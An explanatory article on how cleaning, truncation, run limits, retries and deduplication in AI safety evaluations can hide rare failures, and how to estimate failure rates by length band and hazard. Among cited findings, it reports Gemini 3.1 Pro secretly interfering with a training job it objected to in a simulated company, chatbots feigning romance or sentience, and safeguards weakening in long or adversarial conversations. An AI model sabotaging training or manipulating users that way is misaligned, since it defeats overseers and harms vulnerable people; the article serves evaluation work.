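# How data cleaning can remove the failures that AI safety evaluations look for, and how to estimate rare failure rates instead

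## What a safety evaluation estimates, and how removing 1% of the data can change the answer

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system behaves in a harmful or unwanted way. The evaluator collects a set of inputs (the evaluation set) and runs the system on each one. A judge, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, then decides whether each output is a failure, such as an insult to the user or working instructions for a weapon. One input, the system's output and the judge's score make up one record. For an AI agent that carries out a long task, a record may cover the whole run.

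Developers use safety evaluation results to help decide whether a system is ready for release. For that they need a failure rate, which is the probability that a record drawn from a stated population of uses contains the unwanted behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes this as the probability of C(M(x)), where x is an input drawn at random from the distribution D, M(x) is the system's response, and C(M(x)) means that the detector C flags that response.

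A failure rate means little until the evaluator defines what counts as a failure and which uses the rate covers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared language models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 outputs per model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs. Google's Gemma almost never did, but it answered instead of refusing much more often, in 14.14% of cases. Whether gibberish counts as a failure partly determines which model looks less safe.

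*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of population limits what a measured failure rate represents. A team at OpenAI used about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026 to measure how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved. Another model judged only the last reply in each conversation, and the rates per 100,000 replies were 63.4 for harassment and 3.7 for self-harm. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, among other things, so the team describes its figures as most representative of the remaining traffic.

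### The gap between evaluation and deployment

An evaluation usually tests a system on far fewer queries than it receives in deployment, when people actually use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day from over half a billion users. Friar (2026) reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's products had passed one billion weekly users by September 2026.

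At that scale, very small probabilities matter. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate, so a system that fails once in a million queries and receives a million a day will fail about once a day on average. A random sample of 10,000 of those queries has about a 1% chance of containing any failures. Testing on a representative sample of real use keeps common and rare cases in their true proportions, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it can't measure failure rates precisely once failures are rare enough.

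Jones and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an evaluation can miss failures that later appear in deployment. The evaluation inputs may differ in kind from deployment inputs, which is called distribution shift, or there may be too few of them. Their forecasting method addresses the second problem and assumes that evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Data cleaning can break that assumption. For example, if an evaluator draws a representative sample of real conversations and then deletes the longest ones, the sample no longer matches deployment.

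### Usual behaviour and rare failure

Deleting long conversations makes sense if the aim is to describe what usually happens. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted exchanges per conversation in ShareChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The median was three for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but a minority of very long conversations pulled the means up to 7.5 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini.

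Researchers who study ordinary use have therefore excluded such conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) started with 87,957 conversations and removed 8,412, nearly 10%, because their number of turns fell outside a standard range. Removing them gave a clearer picture of common conversation lengths, which was reasonable because the study was describing users, not estimating a failure rate.

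A failure rate is a different quantity, and much of it may come from the tail, the small share of records with the most extreme length, severity or risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, noting that training models to do well on average leaves them prone to very bad outputs on a small subset of rare inputs. Those inputs aren't necessarily long, though.

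An outlier is a record that lies far from most of the data, according to a rule the analyst chooses. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, leaves the analyst to decide what is abnormal. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Outlier* goes further and assumes that an outlier is "not indicative of possible future behaviour" of data from the same source. That assumption holds for a typing error but not for a real conversation of 300 turns, because deployment will produce more conversations of that length.

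Here, cleaning means any step that removes, shortens, replaces or down-weights records before anyone computes the result. It includes deleting outliers, cutting long inputs to a maximum length, and using trimmed means, which are averages that leave out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values.

### An invented evaluation of 10,000 conversations

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of cleaning. An evaluator randomly samples 10,000 real chatbot conversations. Most are short and rarely contain a failure. One in a hundred has more than 40 turns, and these contain failures much more often.

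| Conversations | Number | Chance of failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (40 turns or fewer) | 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| Long (more than 40 turns) | 100 | 5 in 100 | 5.00 |
| All | 10,000 | about 6.0 in 10,000 | 5.99 |

Suppose the evaluator now drops the longest 1% of conversations as outliers. Those 100 records accounted for about 83% of the expected failures, and the failure rate in the remaining data is 1.0 per 10,000. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a day, the evaluator would forecast 100 failures a day from the cleaned data, but the real figure will be about 600.

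An evaluator could not tell from the cleaned data that the estimate is wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a larger, unseen population, and gives the standard error of a yes-or-no score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. Using the expected rates for p, the standard error is about 2.4 per 10,000 for the full data and 1.0 per 10,000 for the cleaned data, so the wrong estimate has the smaller standard error. Collecting 100 times as many conversations would shrink both standard errors tenfold, but the gap of 5 per 10,000 between the two estimates would remain.

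The evaluator may also see no failures. The cleaned set has 0.99 expected failures left, so it has a 37% chance of containing none, compared with about 0.2% for the full set.

An overall rate of 6 per 10,000 (60 per 100,000) is plausible because it is close to the harassment rate that Williams and colleagues measured, although theirs is a rate per reply. The split between short and long conversations is purely an assumption.

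### Quantiles and the survival function

Statisticians describe a tail by where it begins and how much of the data lies beyond that point. A quantile is a value with a given share of the records at or below it, so the median is the 0.5 quantile. The shortest 9,900 of the 10,000 invented conversations have 40 turns or fewer, so 40 turns can serve as the 0.99 quantile of length, or the 99th percentile.

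The survival function gives the share of records above a value x. MathWorld's *Survival Function* defines it as S(x) = P(X > x). In the invented data, one conversation in a hundred has more than 40 turns, so S(40) = 0.01. The one-in-n level is the value that one record in n is expected to exceed, so 40 turns is the one-in-100 level of length.

Real chat data can have far longer tails than this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) recorded the lengths of 531,044 conversations from a single day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) had more than 500, and 0.1% (about 530) had more than 5,000, so S(500) = 0.012 and S(5,000) = 0.001. The rest of the paper averages only conversations of up to 100 messages, because the mean of such data does not converge as the sample grows. General chatbot traffic has a shorter tail. In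 *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of ChatGPT logs, 3.7% of conversations went beyond ten turns.

Comparing quantiles between test and production data is a quick way to find records that an evaluation cannot contain. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tested customer-service agents in simulated conversations that stopped after at most eight user turns. The 95th percentile in production was ten, so roughly one real conversation in 20 was longer than anything in the test. Comparing medians would not have revealed this gap, because the median simulated conversation had six user turns, compared with three in production. The cap counts as cleaning here because it cut conversations short before the judge saw them.

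The same two tools work for severity or risk instead of length. The sample size limits how rare an event they can measure directly. Among 10,000 records, only about one lies beyond the one-in-10,000 level, so estimates for rarer levels require extrapolation.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Failures can be rare because the inputs that cause them are rare, as with the long conversations above. They can also be rare because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same ordinary request may get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. The chance of failure on one input is called its elicitation probability, and the failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the population of inputs.

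Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, argue that most evaluations vary the inputs but take only one or a few outputs from each. They gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers instead randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

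Mistakes by the judge could inflate such figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests. But it marked only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate, if uniform, is at most about 1 in 50,000. If the judge is about equally reliable on both models, its errors cannot explain most of the Llama result.

Cleaning can affect two systems differently even if both fail 6 times in 10,000. Suppose the first always fails on six inputs in every 10,000, all of them very long, and never fails on the rest, while the second has a 0.06% chance of failing on any input. Dropping the longest 1% of inputs lowers the first system's measured failure rate to zero but leaves the second's unchanged on average. In the invented evaluation, one run per conversation cannot show whether five of the long conversations always fail or all 100 fail 5% of the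 time, but removing the long conversations removes the failures in both cases.

### When cleaning does no harm

Let f be the share of records that the evaluator removes, r the failure rate among those records, and k the rate among the records that remain. The failure rate for the full data is (1 − f)k + fr. The cleaned data give k, which is too low by f(r − k). In the invented evaluation, this error is 0.01 × (0.05 − 0.0001), or 5.0 per 10,000.

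If the removed records fail as often as the others, the error is zero, however many the evaluator removes. Deleting 1% of conversations at random would only make the estimate slightly less precise. If the removed records fail less often, the error changes sign. For example, removing a batch of harmless one-word greetings would raise the estimated failure rate.

Removing only 1% of the records can make the estimated failure rate much too low if those records were much more likely to fail than the rest. If they fail ten times as often, the rate in the cleaned data is about 8% too low. At 100 times it is about 50% too low, and at 500 times, as in the invented evaluation, it is about 83% too low.

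The claim to test is that cleaning distorts a measured failure rate unless removal is unrelated to failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) finds a related effect in forecasts of the worst failures in deployment. When the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains, the forecast tends to be too low, although other errors can make it too high. Both r and k must be measured for each system, and an evaluator who kept no copy of the removed records cannot measure r.

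## Checking whether failures concentrate in long or unusual inputs

Deleting the longest records makes the measured failure rate too low only if those records fail more often than the rest. Two developers have reported that their chatbots did worse in long conversations. Microsoft noticed this in February 2023, during its Bing chatbot's first week. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes the company as saying that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into unhelpful replies.

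Microsoft then limited each session to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* notes that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Because users could not go past five turns, an evaluation that also stopped there would have covered every session length available to them. If a chatbot has no such limit, an evaluation that stops after five turns would miss the long sessions that worried Microsoft.

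OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a similar problem in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI gave no failure rates by conversation length.

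OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI designed those tests to be hard and published no starting rates for them, so the figures don't show how often long conversations fail in ordinary use.

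### Exposure and degradation

Long conversations can fail more often for two reasons. They contain more replies, each of which is another chance to fail (exposure), and the system may behave worse as the conversation goes on (degradation). Deleting long conversations biases the result in either case, but an evaluator can predict failures in long conversations from short ones only if there is no degradation.

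Suppose every reply independently has the same chance h of being a failure. The chance that a conversation of n turns contains at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. With h = 0.0005, that is 0.5% for 10 turns, 2.5% for 50 turns and 9.5% for 200 turns. A 200-turn conversation is therefore 19 times as likely to contain a failure as a 10-turn one, even though the failure rate per reply doesn't rise as the conversation gets longer.

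The failure rate per turn separates the two effects. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures it with survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before an event occurs. The hazard at turn t, written h(t), is the probability of a failure at turn t given that there was none before. To estimate it, the evaluator divides the number of conversations that first failed at turn t by the number that reached turn t without an earlier failure. The probability of completing turn t without any failure is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

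Conversations that end without a failure still count for every turn they reached. Statisticians call them censored, and the survival curve estimated in this way is the Kaplan–Meier curve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the method to agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, treating runs that reached the limit without the event as censored. It also fitted a regression for the hazard of agent i at step t:

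log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xᵢβ

Here αₜ is a separate baseline for each step, and Xᵢ describes the experimental condition and the model family. An evaluator could add the task's topic or difficulty to Xᵢ and then see from αₜ whether risk still rises with the step number.

If the hazard, meaning the chance of failure at each message given no earlier failure, stays flat throughout a conversation, then long conversations fail more often because they contain more messages. If the hazard rises, the system may be degrading, but the later messages may also be harder.

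### Applying this to the invented evaluation

In the invented evaluation, a long conversation is 500 times as likely to contain a failure as a short one. Suppose short conversations average 5 turns and every long one has 100.

| Conversations | Turns | Expected failures | Failures per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 short | 49,500 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |
| 100 long | 10,000 | 5.00 | 0.0005 |

The long conversations have 20 times as many turns, which alone would give each one a 0.2% chance of failure. The actual chance is 5%, so the failure rate per turn is also 25 times higher.

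The higher rate per turn may not be caused by degradation. People may have long conversations about riskier subjects, so the risk would be high from the first message. The evaluator can test this by comparing early and late turns within the long conversations. About two of the five failures should fall in the first 40 turns if the risk is constant, and almost none if the system degrades only after turn 40. But five failures are too few to tell which explanation is right, because even with a constant risk, all five would fall after turn 40 about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

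Failure can also make a conversation longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the chats of people who had suffered psychological harm. Conversations in which the chatbot used certain tactics, such as declaring romantic affection or misrepresenting its sentience, were twice as long as those without them. This is a correlation, but if the tactics did keep people talking, an evaluator who deletes long conversations is deleting them partly for having failed. That effect would also violate the Kaplan–Meier method's assumption that conversations which end early have the same risk of later failure as those that continue.

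One bad reply can also lead to others. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies was the strongest influence sustaining delusional content. If an evaluator counted every bad reply separately, one failure at turn 10 could make all the later turns look dangerous. Counting only the first failure in each conversation avoids this.

But a hazard based on first failures can hide degradation. Suppose 1% of conversations have a 10% chance of failure at every turn and the rest have a 0.01% chance. The overall hazard is 0.11% at the first turn. By turn 50 nearly all the risky conversations have failed and dropped out of the count, so the hazard is about 0.01%, even though no conversation became safer. The overall hazard could therefore stay flat even if the system got worse as conversations went on, so the evaluator should also calculate hazards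 separately for each topic or type of user.

### Experiments with added conversation history

Exposure doesn't affect the comparison when researchers score a single reply and change only the messages before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with real chats from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbot use. Its main test gave each model up to 20 messages from a chat and scored the model's next reply. For GPT-5.4, it also added up to 400 earlier messages from the same chat.

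With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A regression separated the effect of the number of added messages from the effect of the share of earlier replies that already showed the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages was associated with roughly 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour, 6 points more inappropriate relationship behaviour and 4 points less discouragement of harm. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) or on actively helping with harm.

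This is good evidence of degradation, but it comes from a narrow group. The self-harm test used chats from only six people, and the researchers had chosen chats in which the original chatbot behaved badly. The long-history test included only windows with enough earlier messages, so its set of chats differed somewhat from that of the short-history test. GPT-5.4 almost never helped with harm in the main test, so a change there would have been hard to detect.

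The effect of a long conversation history varies by model. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same 12 worrying messages after 0, 50 or 116 turns of an increasingly delusional conversation. Human raters scored the risk of each reply from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew, more strongly challenging the delusion or directing the user to help. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even with no history.

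A test of single messages would have found most of the problem in Grok, missed much of it in GPT-4o, and missed an improvement in Claude and GPT-5.2. Each model gave only one reply per message and history length, and the history became more delusional as it grew longer, so the experiment doesn't show what effect 116 turns of harmless conversation would have.

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy. Qwen2.5 became less accurate and admitted ignorance less often as conversations containing misleading content grew longer. Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every condition tested.

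### Conversations that become more dangerous

Many safety tests use a simulated user who keeps asking for something harmful. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models this way. All three had high rates of safe responses on the first turn, but the rate fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that take images as well as text, also found more harmful responses in longer dialogues. For ten of the models, the largest increase came from a single prompt to a two-turn dialogue, so even a slightly longer test would have exposed much of the weakness.

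*TAF-MED* (2026) gives enough detail to check whether longer conversations fail more often only because they contain more replies. It simulated users who said they intended to treat themselves, and sent models three messages in each of 4,000 conversations. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. If both later replies had kept the first reply's 26.4% failure rate, the expected share would have been about 46%.

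Exposure therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, but degradation may not explain the rest, because the follow-up messages differed from the first. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) warns of the same problem in its own tests, where later turns also brought stronger attacks. Results from persistent attackers also don't apply directly to ordinary long conversations, most of which contain no attack. In *TAF-MED*, failure was already common on the first message, so removing long conversations would have left many failures to find.

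Stopping a conversation early can also make a model look worse than it is. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who was gradually becoming psychotic. The three Claude 4.5 models began treating the messages as possible signs of illness between messages 3 and 6. Six other models did so only between messages 21 and 26, and four never did. An evaluation that stopped at message 20 could not have distinguished those six models from the four.

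### Long agent runs and long reasoning

An AI agent may receive a long input all at once, such as a large document, or build up a long record of its own actions. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of long input by adding up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of padding to harmful and harmless tasks. Padding with random tokens raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and was much lower with the longest padding, although the paper gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and about half the starting rate in another. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

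Fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more harm, because Grok also lost the ability to complete the tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. An evaluator who counted only refusals would record a large decline in safety, even though Grok might not have completed any more harmful tasks.

For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, length also varies between attempts at the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined whether longer attempts go wrong in a different way. They divided error into two parts:

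error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that repeats from one attempt to the next, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is error that changes between attempts. The researchers define incoherence as the share of error due to variance.

They ran each question at least 30 times and split the attempts at that question's median length. They measured length in reasoning tokens for science questions and in number of actions for software tasks. Errors in the longer half were much more incoherent, meaning less predictable, but accuracy was nearly the same in both halves. Removing the longer attempts at each question would therefore barely change the measured accuracy.

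Removing the questions with the longest average reasoning would also remove harder questions, which models get wrong more often. Comparing questions by length therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues report that setting a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent, while spontaneous long reasoning made them far less consistent.

Incoherent errors also make a single run less informative. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, its answer switched between the two options on almost every attempt. An evaluator who asked only once could have recorded either answer as the model's behaviour.

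### Unusual inputs

A short input can still be unusual if it is in a less common language, has an odd format, contains rare tokens or describes a rare situation. These are separate properties, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Random tokens are an extreme case of unusual text. Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano on harmful tasks with random tokens and other kinds of padding. The agent completed more of the harmful work when the padding was fiction or Wikipedia articles than when it was random tokens, and it completed the least when the padding was a mixture of other task descriptions. In this experiment, stranger text made the agent less able to do harm. The result doesn't cover inputs that are rare but meaningful, such as an ordinary request in a less common language.

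The style or content of a message can trigger a failure even in a short exchange. When Nicholls and colleagues sent Grok a first message in the disjointed language typical of some psychoses, it replied in the same style and encouraged the user to let go. In another short exchange, it correctly told a user that it had no romantic feelings, but said it did when the researchers added a name for the chatbot and a shared history to the message.

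Unusual situations can matter even more. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company where the agent had to run a training job it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the job in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar in 1 of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined.

The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so 55% is not Gemini's failure rate in deployment. If one in 100,000 real agent runs resembled this one, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such run, and an outlier rule might well delete it.

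### Failure rates by band

To check whether failures concentrate in long inputs, an evaluator can group the records by length before cleaning them and calculate the failure rate in each group. The evaluator should set the group boundaries before anyone looks at the failures, because moving them afterwards can make a difference between groups appear or disappear. Conversations should be grouped separately by turns and by tokens, since one long document adds tokens but no extra replies. For agents, the number of actions is a third measure of length.

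Each band should show:

- the number of records and the number of replies or actions;
- the number of records with at least one failure, and the rate per record;
- the number of first failures divided by the number of turns reached without an earlier failure.

The rate per record shows how much deleting records would change the overall result. The rate per turn shows whether a difference between bands could be due to the number of turns. A rate per reply, like the one in OpenAI's deployment simulation, can't replace the rate per record because it doesn't add up the risk over a whole conversation.

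Unusualness is harder to measure than length. The evaluator can group inputs by language and format. For rare or odd wording, the evaluator can use a language model to calculate how improbable the user's text is per token, and rank the inputs by that score. The ranking will miss some odd inputs, such as one word repeated a thousand times, because they are easy to predict. A person or another model usually has to label rare situations, because the wording may be ordinary.

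The number of records matters because a band with no failures may simply be too small:

| Records in the band | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 5% | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | less than 0.001% | 5% |

The 100 long conversations in the invented evaluation are enough to detect a 5% failure rate if the evaluator keeps them in one band. If the evaluator splits them into four bands of 25, each band has a 28% chance of showing no failures at that rate. Grouping by both length and unusualness makes the groups smaller still. If 2% of the conversations are unusual, regardless of length, only about two of the 10,000 will be both long and unusual. The evaluator shouldn't delete those two just because neither contains a failure, and would need many more such records to estimate their failure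 rate.

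## Finding where records are dropped, cut short or replaced

An evaluator can lose long or unusual records without deciding to delete them. Evaluation software leaves some records out of the result by default, scores others before they have finished, and replaces some with a second attempt. The evaluator can find these losses by comparing the number of records entering each step of the pipeline with the number leaving it.

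Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a useful example because its manual explains what happens to each kind of incomplete record. The manual calls a record a "sample".

### Choosing inputs and removing duplicates

Cases can be lost before the system runs. For example, the OpenAI team that simulated deployment left out business accounts and conversations with attachments, so the run produced no records of those uses. Logs of the run can't show what was left out beforehand, so the evaluator needs a written account of how the team chose the inputs.

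Removing duplicate inputs can raise or lower the failure rate. Suppose 50 people paste in the same jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), and the system fails on it 10% of the time. Those 50 uses contribute five expected failures, but the single copy left after deduplication contributes 0.1. Deleting 50 copies of "hello" would instead raise the failure rate slightly.

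If the failure rate should cover real uses, the evaluator has to count every copy, either by keeping them all or by keeping one and giving it a weight of 50. Keeping one gives the same rate on average but a noisier estimate, because a single run then counts 50 times.

Analysts often remove unfinished runs when they prepare data. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) list this as a normal step in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, and they removed empty and incomplete runs from their own example of cybersecurity tasks. They say the decision should depend on the aim of the analysis. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator needs at least the number of incomplete runs and their lengths. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading transcripts of different lengths, including some that hit token limits or tool errors. It makes sense to do that before removing any runs.

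### Truncated inputs and outputs

A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. When a conversation doesn't fit, evaluation software may cut part of it and score the reply as usual. The record is still counted, but the model never received the full input.

Another widely used package, lm-evaluation-harness, typically cuts the beginning of the input and keeps the end, according to a blog post by Ryan (2025). In a long chat, the lost part could include the developer's instructions and the user's first messages. Losing instructions that forbid harmful answers might cause extra failures, while losing the start of a gradual manipulation might prevent one.

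The rule also depends on the type of test. When lm-evaluation-harness measures how well a model predicts a whole text, it splits a long text into chunks and keeps all of it, according to its *lm base class*.

The program that runs the model can also affect whether records are cut short. In *vLLM backend crashes with "please provide at least one prompt"*, Ali-Elganzory reported a crash when using the harness with vLLM, one such program. The harness limits the prompt to the context window minus the maximum output length. The model had a window of 4,096 tokens and the test allowed 32,768 tokens of output, so the harness cut the prompt to nothing and vLLM crashed. If the test had allowed 3,000 tokens of output, the prompt limit would have been 1,096 tokens. The harness would then have cut almost half of a 2,000-token conversation, without a crash to alert the evaluator.

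*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shortens documents from the end and never cuts the instructions. This keeps the developer's rules intact, but in a safety test it could delete a malicious instruction hidden near the end of a document. The system would then pass without being exposed to the attack.

Cutting the middle of a text can be just as damaging. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) examined a benchmark that scatters facts through long texts. Cutting each text to 25% of its length removed at least one of the facts in 99.2% of cases. Similarly, a harmful request that depends on several earlier messages could lose its meaning if one of them is cut. The evaluator can detect these cuts by logging the length of every input before and after truncation.

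A limit on output length can also hide failures. *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (2025) found that for some kinds of attack, such as requests written in cipher, safety scores fell as outputs grew beyond 512 tokens. Scores rose for other attacks, possibly because the model had room to add warnings or correct itself. Software bugs can hide failures in the same way. Version 0.4.0 of lm-evaluation-harness sometimes ended outputs too early, according to release notes in Safety CLI's *Lm-eval*.

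*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a simple check for the effect of output limits. For each model and test category, it multiplies the share of outputs that hit the limit by the difference in pass rate between those outputs and the rest. This product has the same form as f(r − k), the error from removing records. The paper flagged products of 0.04 or more and found only one, which was 0.10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model sometimes got stuck producing accent marks in response to adversarial prompts, so the paper classed the problem as a model failure.

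A threshold of 0.04 is far too high for rare failures. In the invented evaluation, dropping the long conversations removes most of the failures but changes the rate by only 0.0005, one-eightieth of the threshold. The check can also miss harm that would have come after the cut, because the judge scores only the part before it.

### Runs that stop at a limit

Inspect can stop a run after a set time, cost, or number of messages, turns or tokens. It still scores such a run, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. In a test of ability, this counts against the system because it didn't finish the task. In a safety test, the scorer may be looking for a harmful act. If the system has done nothing harmful when it reaches the limit, the run counts as safe.

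In the invented evaluation, each long conversation has 100 turns. If the risk per turn is constant, a 40-turn limit would lower the expected number of failures from about 6 to about 3 per 10,000. If the system goes wrong only after turn 40, the expected number would fall to about 1. All 10,000 records would still have a score, so counting missing records would not reveal the problem.

The evaluator can find the affected runs using the turn count and token use that Inspect logs for each run. A run that reached the limit without a failure is censored, so it is evidence of safe behaviour only up to that point.

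Limits can also affect some systems much more than others. *K-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on real scientific requests, and 224 of its 1,602 runs (14%) stopped because they had filled the context window. This happened in 64.6% of runs for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 52.8% for Muse Spark 1.2, but in at most 3.9% for each of the top four systems. Leaving out the truncated runs would have raised the scores of the weakest systems.

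In a safety test, keeping those runs and scoring them as safe could also make the weakest systems look better, because more than half of their runs ended early, which left less time for anything harmful to happen. Giving every system the same window wouldn't remove the difference, because some systems use up their windows faster than others. In *K-Bench*, Grok 4.5 ran out of its 500,000-token window in 11.2% of runs, while a model with a window about half that size ran out in 7.9%.

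Whether a run is cut short can also depend on the type of limit and the software version. Inspect's time limit includes time spent waiting for a busy model provider, so slow service can end a run early. Its working limit excludes most of that waiting. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a correction from 31 October 2026 for some agents that run inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). When such an agent reaches its own limit, Inspect now stops only the agent instead of the whole run.

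### Errors, crashes and retries

Inspect handles software errors differently from limits. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation, but UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains how to set a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, the evaluation continues unless more than 10% of records have errors. Inspect doesn't score the records with errors, and it displays a warning that some failed.

In the invented evaluation, even a 1% tolerance would be too high. All 100 long conversations could crash, and the evaluation would still finish, with an expected failure rate of 1.0 per 10,000.

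The user can set Inspect to score errored records on what the system did before the error. This puts them back in the count, but a scorer that checks for harmful acts may find none in an incomplete run. If the scorer can't handle incomplete runs, the records still have no score.

Inspect can also rerun a record that errored. UK AISI warns that this may shift the distribution, because inputs that trigger a bug get more attempts and so more chances to succeed. It recommends checking whether the results of retried records differ significantly from the rest.

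That check can miss a serious problem. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 5% of runs, and 80% of those harmful runs crash, perhaps because the agent deletes a file that the test needs, while safe runs never crash.

| | No retries | One retry |
|---|---|---|
| True share of runs with harm | 5% | 5% |
| Records left with an error and no score | 4% | 0.16% |
| Harm among scored records | 1.0% | 1.0% |

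Retrying doesn't correct the estimate, but it fills in most of the missing records that might have made the evaluator suspicious. The retried records wouldn't look unusual either, because about 1.0% of the scored second attempts also show harm. Inspect keeps the original errors in a field called `error_retries`, but the evaluator also needs the transcripts of the crashed attempts to find out what the agent did.

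A crash of the whole evaluation program interrupts every run in progress, and long runs are the most likely to be interrupted. In the invented evaluation, long conversations are 1% of the records but contain 17% of the turns. If every turn takes the same time, about 17% of the runs in progress at a random moment will be long.

After such a crash, Inspect keeps a separate copy of the unsaved data for three days and by default repeats the interrupted runs. The user can instead mark them as errors, which helps when the same few hang every time. The log may then show the status "success" even though those runs have no score.

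### Refusals and replacement models

Some Claude models have a safety filter that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that the refusal arrives as a normal response, so an evaluator who looks only for errors will miss it. Inspect normally scores whatever the agent has produced. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* points out that in a test of ability, a refusal typically gets zero and looks the same as a failed attempt. A safety test would usually count the refusal as safe, which is correct only if the deployed system has the same filter.

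Other settings can remove refusals or replace them. The evaluator can make Inspect treat a refusal as an error, and the record then normally gets no score. An Inspect agent called `deepagent` retries a refused request up to three times by default. If the filter lets each attempt through 10% of the time, independently of the others, a request has a 34% chance of getting an answer within four attempts. The system would then look less safe than it would with a single attempt, although this might be realistic if users can also keep trying.

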